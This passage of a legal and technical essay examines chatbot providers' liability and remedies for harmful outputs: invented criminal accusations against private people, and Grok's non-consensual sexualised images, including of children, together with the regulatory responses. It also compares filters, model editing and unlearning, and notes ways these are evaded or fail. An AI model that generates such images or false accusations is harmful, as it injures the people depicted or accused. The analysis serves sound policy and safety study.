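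Russmedia partly supports a duty this broad, because general awareness of a risk was enough to require preventive design. But the marketplace had to check identity and consent, which is easier than investigating whether every accusation is true. A comparable rule for chatbots might prohibit criminal accusations against private individuals unless the system has a reliable source for them. This could do more harm than a duty covering only Weiss, since it could suppress true and useful answers about many people. It would also be a design rule that providers had to follow before receiving any complaint, so Weiss's letter would serve only as evidence that the design had failed.

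### Monitoring one's own answers

A provider might object that the broader classes would force it to monitor everything its chatbot says. The ban on general monitoring in Article 8 of the DSA is little help if the answers are the provider's own content, because the ban covers only intermediary services. The ban's purpose is also little help, since the CJEU in the Poland case treated the corresponding rule in Article 17 of the Copyright Directive as a safeguard for platform users' freedom of expression. A company that publishes its own content, such as a newspaper, has no comparable right to avoid reading it first.

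But unlike a newspaper, a chatbot provider cannot have editors read every answer, and checking the answers means processing private conversations in which users may have disclosed a great deal about themselves. An overcautious filter would also restrict users' right to receive information. These interests count even if the provider is not a host, because the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights protects freedom of expression and information, privacy, and the freedom to conduct a business.

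Feng rejects a general duty of proactive monitoring by balancing fundamental rights, so her position does not depend on Article 8. This balancing protects providers less reliably than a statutory ban would, because a court can weigh the provider's interests against the seriousness of the harm and the cost of prevention. A provider that already filters every answer automatically for its own purposes will find it harder to argue that checking for one more accusation is an intolerable burden.

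The ban may still cover documents that the service merely stores for its users. But if a stored document accuses Weiss of fraud and the chatbot repeats the accusation in its own answer to another user, the provider cannot rely on the document's status to protect that answer.

Whether the ban on general monitoring applies makes little difference to the fraud claim about Weiss, because even a host can be required to prevent one specified claim about one person. The ban matters much more for false accusations against people who have never complained. To make a provider prevent those as well, a court would first have to treat the answers as the provider's own content, or rely on data protection law as the Court of Justice did in Russmedia.

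## A whole class under notice: sexualised images of real people

The case for protecting people who have never complained is strongest for sexualised images. In late 2025, users of the social network X discovered that Grok, the xAI chatbot that had made the false claim about Campact, would edit photographs to undress the people in them if asked. Regulators soon contacted X about these images in general, without waiting for each victim to report her own, so the episode is a good test of what notice about a whole class of outputs can achieve.

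### What X changed and what others found

*Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act* (Vergnolle, 2026) describes how users could give Grok a picture and a few words and have it undress real people, including children, and put them in sexualised positions. The Decoder's *European Commission opens new investigation into X over Grok* reports an estimate by the New York Times and the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, that Grok published at least 1.8 million sexualised images of women on X in nine days. Vergnolle cites the Center's figure of at least 23,000 images of child sexual abuse. Computer Weekly's *Ofcom begins investigation of explicit image generation on Grok* reports that a separate study by AI Forensics drew on 50,000 posts that mentioned Grok, starting on 25 December.

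These figures cover only material on X and leave out images that users made privately and never posted there. "Sexualised" is also a broader category than "unlawful", and some of the 1.8 million images may show women who agreed or who do not exist. The estimate still works out at 200,000 images a day. If each had led to a notice that took a minute to examine, X would have needed more than 400 full-time reviewers. Vergnolle cites a report that Grok's safety team had two or three people for most of 2025.

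Ofcom, the British communications regulator, contacted X on 5 January 2026 and demanded an answer by 9 January, according to The Decoder's *UK regulator investigates X over Grok AI's role in generating sexualized deepfakes*. Brussels Signal's *EC opens formal investigation into Musk’s Grok after sexualised pics go viral* (2026) reports that X also received an order in January to keep all its internal records about Grok until at least the end of the year.

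The company first limited the function to paying subscribers. The Record's *UK launches formal investigation* reports that the flow of images then slowed but did not stop. That is unsurprising, since the company had reduced the number of people who could make such images without treating the images themselves as unacceptable. Ofcom opened a formal investigation on 12 January.

A few days later X announced a second restriction, under which Grok would stop "undressing" real people in places where this is illegal, according to IT Brief UK's *Ofcom probes X over Grok deepfake sexual imagery risk* (2026). CMS's *Grok in deep trouble over deepfakes?* reports that Ofcom called X's measures a "welcome development" on 15 January but kept its case open.

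The second restriction did not work reliably either. Offlimits, a Dutch non-profit that had taken xAI and X to court, wrote to them on 11 March that it was still easy to make illegal images with a free or paid Grok account, and that Grok did not check whether the people shown had consented or were adults. PPC Land's *Dutch court bans Grok from generating non-consensual nude images* quotes the letter. Offlimits also told the court about a video that Grok had generated without checking for consent, and the defendants did not dispute this. The video proves that the restriction could fail but not how often it did, so the restriction may still have prevented many images.

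Ofcom was in a better position to measure how often Grok still produced such images. It announced an audit for February and March in which its researchers would use Ofcom's own accounts and devices, according to Digital Policy Alert. But Ofcom's October summary of the case gives no figure for this.

In June, IBTimes UK's *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge* (2026) covered an investigation that found explicit AI-generated material still on xAI's platform. Hosting old images is a separate failure from generating new ones, because a company can stop generating them and still leave thousands online.

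### Reporting one image at a time

The American Take It Down Act of 2025 requires platforms that carry users' content to remove an intimate image published without consent, including an AI-generated one, within 48 hours of a valid request from the person shown or someone acting for them. Platforms must also make reasonable efforts to remove known identical copies. A notice about one image therefore creates a duty that covers only the narrowest class in the table above, and the platform does not have to stop anyone from generating a different image of the same person.

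Shultz, Heumann and colleagues (2026) point out in *Targeted and Ignored* that British rules now also set a 48-hour deadline, whereas the DSA, the GDPR and the recent amendments to the EU's AI Act contain no fixed deadline. A deadline helps because a victim of a sexual deepfake cannot wait weeks for an answer. But many people can see and copy an image in two days, and the victim has to find it before the 48 hours can start.

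Shultz and colleagues searched 200 websites for the names of all 720 members of the European Parliament. They linked 50 members, 46 of them women, to deepfake pornography, but found live manipulated images of only eight. Another 22 appeared on "gateway" sites, which put a politician's biography or portrait next to a link to an AI tool that can digitally undress her. A rule requiring the removal of images does little for those 22, because the page may contain no fake image to report until a visitor makes one.

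A victim can also ask a court for broader protection. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *UK MP asks High Court to force xAI to stop Grok* that Jess Asato, a British member of parliament, asked the High Court in July 2026 to order xAI to build permanent safeguards into Grok. Her claim concerns any sexualised image of her, much as Anna Weiss's letter concerns the fraud accusation in any wording. An order in those terms would protect her from future images, but other women would have to bring their own claims.

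### Duties that apply before any notice

The European Commission opened proceedings against X under the DSA on 26 January 2026. As a very large online platform, X must assess and reduce the systemic risks of its service, including the spread of illegal content. It must also send the Commission a special risk report before it introduces a function that critically changes those risks. The Commission's investigation covers whether X did either for Grok (European Commission, *Commission investigates Grok and X's recommender systems under the Digital Services Act*, 2026). Neither duty depends on a notice, and the reporting duty hardly could, because it applies before the function is launched.

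According to Vergnolle, X had published three annual risk reports, none of which mentioned Grok. In one, X classed the spread of child sexual abuse material as a "low risk item". Vergnolle argues that X should have assessed Grok because it is either part of X's service or a related system. That seems right, because Grok posted its images directly on X, and if a platform could leave such a function out of its reports, it could choose which risks to assess.

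The Commission had not decided the case by 3 December 2026, more than ten months after opening it. It could have imposed interim measures in the meantime, as The Brussels Times' *EU opens fresh probe into X over sexually explicit images* (2026) notes. The Commission had fined X €120 million under the DSA in December 2025, but SCL's *European Commission investigates Grok and X recommender systems* explains that the fine was for other breaches, such as a lack of transparency in advertising.

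Under Britain's Online Safety Act, platforms must take proportionate measures to keep users from encountering intimate image abuse and child sexual abuse material, even without notice of it. They must also remove such material swiftly once they become aware of it. Ofcom's *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company and its compliance with duties* (2026) sets out both duties. The case was still open in October, and a breach could cost X up to £18 million or 10 per cent of its qualifying worldwide revenue, whichever is greater.

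On 14 October, Ofcom narrowed the case to illegal content. It had also been examining whether children could see pornography on X, and had found that some unverified accounts could get past the age restrictions under specific conditions. X fixed this immediately after Ofcom raised it. Notice worked well there, perhaps because Ofcom had identified a specific defect that was simple to fix.

The Act has a large gap for generative models. Ofcom (2026) explained in February that the Act generally does not cover images a chatbot makes without searching the internet, unless the images are pornographic or users can share them with each other on the service. For pornographic images, the Act requires providers to check users' ages, which does not protect the person in the picture. Ofcom therefore could not investigate the creation of illegal images by the standalone Grok service, although it could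 investigate X for letting similar images spread. Since 6 February it has been unlawful in Britain to create such an image or ask for one, but that rule targets the user who makes the request.

The newest European rule is the AI Act's ban on AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or intimate images of real people without their consent. Since 2 December 2026, nobody has been allowed to put such a system on the EU market or use it there. According to Kitson (2026), in *EU ban on AI nudification apps takes effect*, providers need adequate technical safeguards, such as abuse detection, before they offer a system. A general image generator can therefore remain on the market if its safeguards are adequate, and a notice would matter mainly as evidence that they are not.

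Under the ban, victims can complain to the authorities or go directly to court, and fines can reach €35 million or 7 per cent of a company's worldwide turnover. Commissioner Henna Virkkunen says in the European Commission's *EU ban on AI ‘nudification’ apps starts to apply* that removing content after the harm is done is "not nearly enough".

Vergnolle doubts that Europe needed another rule when it had not enforced the existing ones. The criticism is fair in X's case. But the DSA's strictest duties cover only the largest platforms, and Shultz and colleagues found that most of the harm occurs on small sites, many of them offshore. The ban legally covers those sites, but NewsIreland.EU's *EU bans AI ‘nudification’ apps but apps still online* (2026) reported on 3 December that nine of the ten most popular "nudification" websites were still accessible in the EU. One day is too little time to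 judge a law, though a site that ignored earlier complaints may well ignore the ban too. The Commission has also asked Apple, Google and Meta what they are doing to keep people from reaching such apps through their services.

### The Amsterdam injunction

The clearest order against xAI itself came from the Amsterdam District Court on 26 March 2026, in the case Offlimits brought. IRIS Legal Observations reports that the court prohibited xAI from generating or distributing images that fully or partially undress Dutch residents without their explicit consent, and banned child sexual abuse material in the Netherlands. It also barred X from offering Grok on its platform while users could make such images with it. The penalty for non-compliance is €100,000 a day, capped at €10 million, so it stops accruing after 100 days.

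This was a preliminary injunction, and a full trial could end differently. The order does not require anyone to report an image, and it protects people who have never heard of the case. But it is compatible with a rule that requires notice of the class of images, because X had known about the problem since 5 January at the latest and Offlimits had written to the defendants before the hearing.

The court held them to a strict standard. Tech Policy Press' *Dutch Court Orders X, Grok to Stop AI-Generated Sexual Abuse Content* reports that the ruling depended on whether they had made it impossible to generate the images. The judge accepted that X had done some work but found it unclear whether the changes were effective, according to The Record's *Dutch court threatens xAI with fines*. This standard would be unreasonable for Weiss's chatbot, but an image service can come much closer to meeting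 it by refusing to make any sexualised edits to photographs of real people.

The order also exposes a flaw in X's January restriction, which applied only where the conduct is illegal. A user in a country without such a law could still digitally undress a woman from Utrecht in a photograph. Offlimits (2026) argues that the order amounts to a worldwide ban because Grok does not check where the people in the pictures live. That is the winning side's interpretation, but it is hard to see how else xAI could comply.

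### Why a general warning is enough

A warning that a chatbot undresses people in photographs without their consent can serve as notice about all of them, even though the provider does not know who has consented. The provider can safely assume that a person in a photograph has not agreed to a stranger's request to undress her, and leave it to the user to show otherwise. For images of children, consent is irrelevant. A warning that a chatbot invents convictions, by contrast, is too general to serve as notice about Weiss, because the provider cannot assume that every report of a conviction is false.

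A broad duty restricts many fewer legitimate uses here than it would for accusations of crime, because a provider can withdraw the function that undresses people and leave the rest of its image editor intact. Weiss's provider cannot do the same, because it has no separate function for inventing convictions. A broad duty here also fits the exception that the BGH suggested in 2013 for child sexual abuse material.

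The harm is also harder to undo. If Weiss's customer learns that the conviction was invented, he may order the cake after all. But someone who learns that a nude picture is fake has still seen it, and the woman it depicts knows he saw it.

It is therefore hard to defend a provider that waits even for a general warning. According to Brussels Signal, other major AI companies already had stricter filters than Grok, so the danger was foreseeable and at least some precautions were available. X certainly knew of the risk once Ofcom contacted it in January, but a company launching such a function could have worked out the risk for itself.

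### Consent, swimwear and art

Faisal (2026) explains in *EU Bans AI 'Nudify' Apps and Non-Consensual Sexual Deepfakes From December 2* that the AI Act requires consent to be freely given, specific, informed, unambiguous and explicit. A provider cannot establish this with a tick-box. It would have to verify that the person giving permission is the person in the photograph, probably by collecting identity documents or face scans, and it would then hold very sensitive records about people who had done nothing wrong. Refusing all requests for sexualised images of real people is simpler. This blocks some lawful images, such as those an adult performer wants of herself, but that loss seems small beside the harm done by non-consensual images.

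Swimwear images are harder to judge because the picture alone may not show what is wrong. The ban covers realistic depictions of an identifiable person's intimate parts or of that person in sexually explicit activity. An edited photograph that puts a clothed colleague in a bikini may show neither. The Amsterdam order is broader. Cyprus Mail's *Dutch court rules against Grok over AI generated undressing images* (2026) translates it as applying to people "partially or wholly stripped naked". Yet a customer of an online shop might make almost the same picture of herself to see whether the bikini suits her. A filter that examines only the finished image will treat the two alike, so the provider also has to consider the original photograph and what the user asked for. The Commission could usefully settle this point in its guidelines on the ban, which are open for comment in draft until 8 January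 2027.

The ban covers only realistic images, so an obvious cartoon of a naked president falls outside it. At least on the wording Faisal gives, the ban does cover a photorealistic satire of the same president, even if it makes a political point that a newspaper could lawfully make with a drawing. Courts may have to decide how far freedom of expression protects such work.

It can also be hard for a provider to tell whether an image depicts a real person. An uploaded photograph or a typed name is a good indication that it does. But when an artist requests a nude figure without naming anyone, the model may produce a face that happens to resemble a real person's. No general safeguard will reliably catch that, and the provider will probably learn of it only if that person recognises herself and notifies the provider.

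## What a provider can change after a notice

Anna Weiss's provider cannot solve the problem by withdrawing one function, so it must change some other part of the service. It can act on the question before it reaches the model, the documents the search tool retrieves, the standing instructions, the model itself, or the answer before the user sees it. Changes outside the model are usually quick and easy to reverse, while changes to the model take longer and can alter answers unrelated to Weiss.

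### Blocking words and names

The simplest measure is to block any answer that contains a phrase from a forbidden list. An engineer can add a phrase in minutes, and checking an answer against the list takes almost no computation. But the chatbot's wording varies, so a provider that relies on such a list will be tempted to block her name instead.

ChatGPT had blocks of this kind in 2024. In late November, users noticed that it broke off whenever it was about to write "David Mayer". It did the same with a few other names, including Brian Hood and Jonathan Turley. ChatGPT had falsely described Hood, an Australian mayor, as guilty of bribery that he had helped to expose. Turley is the law professor it had named in the invented harassment scandal. OpenAI said that one of its tools had flagged "David Mayer" by mistake, and lifted that block.

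The block on Hood's name stopped the false accusation, but it also stopped ChatGPT from telling users that he had been the whistleblower, and it affected everyone else called Brian Hood. A website owner could also have put a blocked name on a page to keep ChatGPT from summarising it.

OpenAI had described this trade-off itself in response to a complaint from Max Schrems, founder of the Austrian privacy organisation noyb. ChatGPT kept giving the wrong date of birth for him. According to noyb's *ChatGPT provides false information about people, and OpenAI can’t correct it* (2024), OpenAI refused to correct or erase the date because it was not possible to correct data. It could block data on prompts containing his name, but only by blocking all information about him. noyb's complaint did not name him, but he confirmed to Fortune (2024) that he was the complainant.

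OpenAI's answer is correct for a filter that detects only names. A filter that also detects what a sentence says about a person could remove the date of birth and keep the rest of the model's output.

### Filters that compare meaning

In 2023 Henderson and colleagues called for copyright filters that rely on meaning instead of matching words. One common technique uses embeddings, lists of numbers that represent pieces of text. Lee and colleagues explain that texts with similar meanings get similar numbers. The provider can compute an embedding for the claim "Anna Weiss, the baker in Kassel, has a conviction for fraud" and store it with the embeddings of other reported claims. It then computes an embedding for each sentence of a new answer and searches the stored list for the closest claims. This search is fast even with a very long list, and it can find "the baker found guilty of cheating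 her suppliers" even though it shares hardly any words with the stored claim.

Similarity is not enough, because "Anna Weiss has never had a conviction for fraud" is also very close to the stored claim. The provider therefore needs a second step, in which a classifier (a model that sorts text into categories) decides whether the answer actually makes the accusation about this Anna Weiss. The classifier needs the whole conversation, because an answer can make the accusation without containing her name or a crime. For example, if a customer asks about the baker and then asks whether she has ever been in trouble with the law, the answer might be "Yes, in 2021".

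The provider can also run a classifier on each question to identify those about Weiss and trigger a closer check of the answer, though the classifier cannot show whether the answer will be false. If the filter finds the accusation in the answer, the provider can have the model generate a new answer or remove the sentence containing the accusation. Either is less disruptive than refusing to discuss her.

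Most chatbots display an answer while the model is still producing it, so a provider that checks answers must either hold back each sentence until the check is complete or risk showing the accusation before removing it. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes output filters for Anthropic's Claude that assess text as it appears, built to block help with chemical weapons and similar dangers. The version designed for practical use increased refusals in ordinary traffic by 0.38 percentage points and the computing required by 23.7 per cent.

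A filter for reported claims could need less computation than a chemical weapons filter, since the classifier only has to run when the first search finds a close match. But its task is harder in one way, because it has to work out which of several people with the same name a sentence describes. Mistakes will lead it to block lawful answers, such as a report about another Anna Weiss who really has a conviction.

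The list of claims is also dangerous, because it links named people to the accusations they want to suppress. A leak would spread thousands of these accusations at once.

A provider that already has the software could have this filter ready within days, and it is probably the best immediate response to Weiss's letter. The filter covers the fraud accusation in most wordings and languages, and the provider can delete the entry if the notice turns out to be dishonest.

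### Correcting and checking the sources

If the accusation came from a court report about a different Anna Weiss, the provider could stop the search tool from using that report for questions about the baker, or add a note that the report concerns someone else. Either change takes hours at most. But the provider also has to find any copies on other websites, and it must keep the report available for questions about the woman who was convicted.

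Google's overviews about the Munich publishers also changed after the publishers complained. According to LG München I (2026), Google explained that the text had changed through "machine learning", which leaves unclear whether anyone corrected a source, retrained a model or merely waited. The victim therefore has little reason to expect the correction to last.

The Munich court expected Google to compare its overviews with their source pages, which goes further than removing a bad page. The court mentioned "control mechanisms" for this purpose. A program could split an answer into individual claims and find the source passages that deal with each one. A second model would then check whether those passages support the claim, and the service would remove or rewrite any claim without support. Google already has part of what it needs, because its overviews attach links to individual sections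 of the text. However, *German court holds Google liable for false AI Overview answers* (Bonk, 2026) mentions a study that found overviews regularly include facts that their cited sources do not support.

The check must compare people and companies as well as accusations. In the Munich case, a careless check would approve the accusation about invented telephone calls because it appears in the law firm's warning, although the warning concerned another company.

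A source can also be unreliable, like the customer reviews that Google cited in Munich. The provider could require better sources, such as a court publication or an established newspaper, for serious accusations. This would reduce the risk but also suppress some true accusations that have appeared only on a blog.

If the model answers without searching, there is nothing to compare its answer with. The provider can make the chatbot search before it answers questions about named people, and say that it found nothing if the search is empty. OpenAI has made a similar change. Arve Hjalmar Holmen, a Norwegian who is not a public figure, asked ChatGPT who he was. It falsely answered that he had murdered two of his sons and been sentenced to 21 years in prison, but it gave the correct number of sons and his real home town. noyb's *AI hallucinations* (2025) reports that ChatGPT stopped telling this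 story after OpenAI had it search the internet for people.

This is encouraging, but it does not show how reliable the fix is. In its formal complaint, noyb (2025) says more cautiously that ChatGPT "might" now be less likely to repeat the story. The original conversation also remained available at its permanent link, so a provider that corrects future answers still has to delete the old one separately.

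### Adding an instruction

The provider can also add a sentence to the standing instructions, such as "Do not state that Anna Weiss, the baker in Kassel, has a conviction for fraud." This takes minutes and can work for wordings nobody has thought of. The instruction makes the accusation less likely, but the model may still produce it, especially in a long conversation, where the instruction is a small part of the text that influences the answer.

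This approach becomes impractical as notices accumulate. Ten thousand instructions of twenty words each would come to 200,000 words, nearly all of them irrelevant to any given question. It is better to add the instruction about Weiss only when a classifier finds that the user is asking about her. The classifier would miss a user who asks which bakers in Kassel have a criminal record, because Weiss's name would not appear until the answer.

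The wording of the instruction also matters, because a user may be able to make the chatbot reveal it. If the instruction mentions fraud, the user could learn of the accusation it is meant to prevent. The provider could instead tell the model to make no statement about criminal matters involving the baker unless a reliable source supports it. This also covers other invented crimes, such as theft, and still lets the chatbot report a real conviction later.

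### Training the model to admit ignorance

The provider can change the model itself by fine-tuning it, which means training it further on a smaller set of examples. For Weiss, these would be questions about her in many wordings and languages, with answers that do not accuse her of anything. The provider should include questions about people with real convictions, or the model may learn to deny every conviction. The provider also has to retest the whole model before releasing it, so fine-tuning will usually take weeks.

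This is a lot of work for one letter, and it makes more sense as a way to reduce invented accusations generally. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, show why a general approach is promising. They asked a model for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave three different dates, all wrong. Birthdays follow no learnable pattern, so a model cannot work out a date that its training data barely mention. Their analysis suggests that if 20 per cent of birthdays appear exactly once in the data, a model will get at least 20 per cent of birthdays wrong after its initial training.

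This explains Schrems's problem rather well. It also suggests a remedy, because a model can decline to give a date. Kalai and colleagues argue that common tests encourage guessing, because a lucky guess raises the score while "I don't know" earns no credit. Developers can change this by penalising confident errors more heavily than admissions of ignorance. A chatbot trained this way would more often say that it has no information about Weiss's past, even if nobody had reported her case. It would also sometimes say it doesn't know when it could have answered correctly.

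### Editing a fact in the parameters

Model editing promises a smaller change. Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, developed an early method called ROME, and used it to make a model place the Eiffel Tower in Rome. The method treats part of the model as a table of associations. A matrix W (a grid of parameters) turns a list of numbers k, which represents a subject such as the Eiffel Tower, into another list v, which represents what the model associates with it. The editor calculates a new matrix W′ such that

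W′k = v′,

where v′ leads to the desired answer. Of all the matrices that meet this condition, the method chooses one that changes the results for other subjects as little as possible. No retraining is necessary, and an edit can take seconds or minutes.

Weiss's case does not fit this method well. The Eiffel Tower edit replaces Paris with another city, but the claim that Weiss was convicted should be removed without a replacement. The editor could try to insert "has no convictions", but that might make the chatbot bring up the subject of convictions when a customer asks about bread. The method also identifies her mainly by name, so the edit could change answers about other people called Anna Weiss. If the model makes up the accusation anew each time from her name and trade, there may be no stable association to replace.

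*The Mirage of Model Editing* (Yang, Sun and colleagues, 2025) tested editing methods on ordinary question answering and found that they succeeded in 38.5 per cent of cases, compared with about 96 per cent in earlier work. One important reason for the gap was that earlier tests fed the model the correct words of the answer as it went along, so an early mistake could not affect the rest. The methods also failed badly after only 1,000 successive edits to the same model. A large provider might receive that many notices quickly, so these methods would be poorly suited to handling them.

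### Unlearning

Machine unlearning aims to make a model behave as if it had never seen certain training data, without retraining it from scratch. The provider first assembles a forget set F, containing what the model should no longer produce, and a retain set R, containing what it should still be able to do. Training normally lowers the loss, a number that measures how improbable the model considers the correct text. For an answer with probability P, the loss is −log P. A basic form of unlearning raises the loss on F and keeps it low on R by minimising

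−L(F) + λL(R),

where L is the average loss on each set and λ determines how much weight the provider gives to preserving the rest. If the model gives an accusing answer a probability of 2 per cent, its loss is about 3.9. Reducing the probability to 0.02 per cent raises the loss to about 8.5.

The loss on F can rise without limit, so a program that raises it too far can damage the model so badly that it produces nonsense. Newer methods limit the increase or train the model to give a harmless answer instead. The provider also has to choose R carefully. If R contains nothing about other bakers or other fraud cases, the program does little to preserve the model's ability to answer questions about them.

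Weiss's case poses a more basic difficulty because success is usually judged against a model retrained without the data in F. If no document accuses her, there is nothing to leave out, and the retrained model could generate the same false claim of a conviction. The provider would have to fill F with accusing answers the model has produced. This would train the model to avoid a kind of answer, which is closer to fine-tuning than to making it forget.

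Even where the model did learn a fact from its training data, unlearning may only suppress it. Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, tested this by retraining models on some of the facts that unlearning was supposed to have removed, then asking about others that could not be worked out from the first group. The models recovered 88 per cent of their original accuracy on the others, so most of the information must still have been in the parameters.

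Suppressed information can also return by accident. Providers often store a model's parameters with less precision to make it cheaper to run. In *Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization*, Zhiwei Zhang and colleagues (2025) tested how this affects unlearning methods designed to preserve the model's other abilities. On average, the models kept 21 per cent of the knowledge they were supposed to forget, rising to 83 per cent after the researchers reduced the precision to four bits per parameter.

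Weiss does not need the accusation to be gone from the parameters, as long as no user ever reads it. For her, suppression is good enough if it lasts. But a provider that relies on unlearning has to check her case again whenever it compresses or updates the model, whereas a filter on the answers can stay in place when the model changes. (The difference between suppression and removal matters more when a developer releases the parameters and others can alter them.)

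### What the right to rectification adds

Under Article 16 of the GDPR, people can demand the correction of inaccurate personal data about them. noyb argues that a provider cannot meet this duty with a filter alone, because the GDPR applies to data a company processes internally as well as data it shows to users. Holmen first complained to OpenAI directly and, according to noyb, received only a standard reply. noyb then asked the Norwegian data protection authority to order OpenAI to delete the defamatory output and fine-tune its model.

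noyb's argument is convincing for an ordinary database, where a company could hide a false entry from customers and still use it for its own decisions. It is weaker for a model that contains no entry about Holmen's supposed crimes and can only generate one. Jansen, in *When AI hallucinates facts about individuals*, makes the related point that such inventions do not reproduce incorrect training data. The article raises the prior question of whether every invented statement about an identifiable person is personal data at all, and suggests that this depends on whether the statement appears factual or fictional. A chatbot's answer that a court convicted Anna Weiss in 2021 clearly appears factual.

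A sensible reading of the right would require the provider to make its answers accurate by any means that work, not necessarily by changing the parameters. On that reading, OpenAI's statement that it could not correct the data would not have sufficiently answered Schrems, because the company could still have tried to stop ChatGPT from giving a date. But hiding everything about him would not have been a proper correction either.

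OpenAI has also offered to change what it uses for future training. The Irish Data Protection Commission's *Record of Amicable Resolution for the Purpose of EDPB Guidelines 06/2022* (2025) describes a separate complaint by a person in the Netherlands seeking access to their data. OpenAI said that its training data do not link information to identities and have no index of people. It said it could search the data for a specific identifier, such as an email address, but this would not find everything about a person. It found no instance of the complainant's address and promised to filter their verified personal data out of future training runs. The regulator closed the case after the complainant did not respond, so it did not rule on whether this was enough.

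Such a filter would do little for Weiss. It takes effect only when the provider trains a new model, which can take months. It could also remove accurate information about her bakery, which might make a model more likely to guess. OpenAI has a form for requesting the removal of personal data, but according to The Decoder's *OpenAI introduces personal data removal form as ChatGPT faces criticism*, it is doubtful that the form will solve the problem of false information.

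Neither of noyb's complaints has produced a decision. noyb filed the first with the Austrian authority on 29 April 2024. According to noyb's *C078 OpenAI OpCo, LLC*, the authority tried to arrange a settlement, then concluded in September that the case was not for Austria alone. By January 2025 it was with the Irish regulator's complaints unit. noyb's case list, *Artificial Intelligence*, still showed the complaint as pending in October 2026.

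noyb tried to keep Holmen's complaint, which it filed on 20 March 2025, out of Ireland. It directed the complaint against OpenAI's American company and argued that the Irish office mainly handled sales. This did not work. noyb recorded on 30 June 2025 that the Irish regulator was now in charge, and the case was still pending at noyb in about November 2026. The Cross-Border Data Forum explains that OpenAI's Irish company brought it under the GDPR's "one-stop-shop" system, which gives one national authority the lead in cross-border cases. Until that authority decides, providers have no ruling from these cases on whether filtering the output is enough.

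### Restricting a feature

If more precise measures fail, the provider can restrict what the service does. It could stop the chatbot from answering questions about private individuals' criminal records, or let it provide only links to sources. This would prevent most invented convictions, but users would also lose accurate summaries of court cases.

Users lose less when they have an alternative. Google could stop showing an AI Overview when someone searches for a company's name with a word like "scam", and users would still see the ordinary search results. They would have to read a few pages themselves, which seems a small inconvenience compared with a false accusation of fraud. Weiss's provider could do something similar for questions about crimes if its chatbot can search the web.

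Weiss's provider would do best to combine several measures. It could add her claim to a meaning-based filter immediately, require a source for any criminal accusation against her, and use her case as one of many examples when it next trains the model. None of these will reliably stop a user who tries to get around them, but her main worry is customers who ask innocent questions.

The table matches the measures to the four output classes described earlier. The times are rough estimates for a provider that already has the necessary software.

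| Measure | The sentence in the screenshot | The fraud claim in any wording | Any false criminal accusation against her | False criminal accusations against anyone | Time needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phrase block | Yes | Rarely | No | No | Minutes |
| Name block | Yes, but blocks everything else about her | Mostly, with the same cost | Mostly, with the same cost | No | Minutes |
| Meaning-based filter | Yes | Mostly | Only by withholding true accusations too | Only by withholding true accusations too | Days |
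| Removing a bad source | If that source is the cause | If that source is the cause | If that source is the cause | No | Hours |
| Checking claims against sources | If no source supports it | If no source supports it | Unsupported accusations only | Unsupported accusations only | Hours for one person, longer for everyone |
| Added instruction | Partly | Partly | Partly | Partly, as a general rule | Minutes |
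| Fine-tuning | Partly | Partly | Partly | Partly, by reducing guesses | Weeks |
| Model editing | Unreliable | Unreliable | Poor fit | No | Minutes, plus testing |
| Unlearning | Partly | Partly, but may not last | Poor fit | No | Days to weeks |
| Restricting answers about crime | Yes | Mostly | Mostly, including true accusations | Mostly, including true accusations | Days |

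## How to tell whether prevention works

Suppose Anna Weiss's provider has added the accusation against her to its filter. The chatbot made the accusation in only a small share of its answers even before the change, so a few harmless test answers are weak evidence that the filter works. The provider has to measure three rates.

The recurrence rate is the share of relevant requests that still produce the reported kind of output after the provider has acted. In Weiss's case, the relevant requests are those that lead the chatbot to talk about her. The detection rate is the share of accusing answers that the filter stops. The false-block rate is the share of harmless answers that it stops by mistake. Weiss mainly cares about the recurrence rate. But a provider could bring that rate to zero by blocking every answer about her, so it is of little use without the false-block rate.

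### One claim, and a whole class

The figures in the next two examples are invented. Suppose that 2,000 answers a day name Weiss and that 100 of them repeat the falsehood. A filter with a detection rate of 90 per cent and a false-block rate of 2 per cent stops 90 of the false answers and misses 10. It also blocks 38 of the 1,900 harmless answers. The recurrence rate falls from 5 per cent to 0.5 per cent, and about 70 per cent of the blocks are correct. That seems a reasonable trade-off for the bakery's customers, though ten answers a day still call her a fraudster.

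Now suppose that a provider must stop a whole class of harmful outputs across its service, which produces 100 million outputs a day, 1,000 of them harmful. This filter is better: it catches 95 per cent of harmful outputs and wrongly blocks 0.1 per cent of harmless ones. Each day it stops 950 harmful outputs and misses 50, but it also blocks about 100,000 harmless ones, so fewer than one in 100 of the outputs it blocks are harmful.

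The second filter does so much worse because the harmful outputs are so rare. One answer in 20 about Weiss was false, whereas here only one output in 100,000 is harmful, and even a tiny error rate adds up over the remaining 99,999,000. If h is the harmful share of all outputs, d the detection rate and f the false-block rate, then

share of blocks that are right = dh / (dh + f(1 − h)).

With the same filter, the result changes greatly as the class becomes commoner:

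| Harmful outputs a day, out of 100 million | Stopped | Missed | Harmless outputs blocked | Share of blocks that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 950 | 50 | about 100,000 | 0.9% |
| 100,000 | 95,000 | 5,000 | 99,900 | 49% |
| 1,000,000 | 950,000 | 50,000 | 99,000 | 91% |

When harmful outputs are rare, a provider can send everything the filter flags to a second, more careful classifier. If, in the first row, that classifier confirmed 95 per cent of the harmful outputs it received and wrongly confirmed 1 per cent of the harmless ones, the service would block about 900 harmful outputs and 1,000 harmless ones. The provider can also respond more mildly. *vLLM Semantic Router* (2026) describes software that directs requests to different models and lets an operator put a warning above a doubtful answer or merely log it. Warnings on 100,000 harmless answers would be a nuisance, but users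 would still get the answers.

### What existing filters achieve

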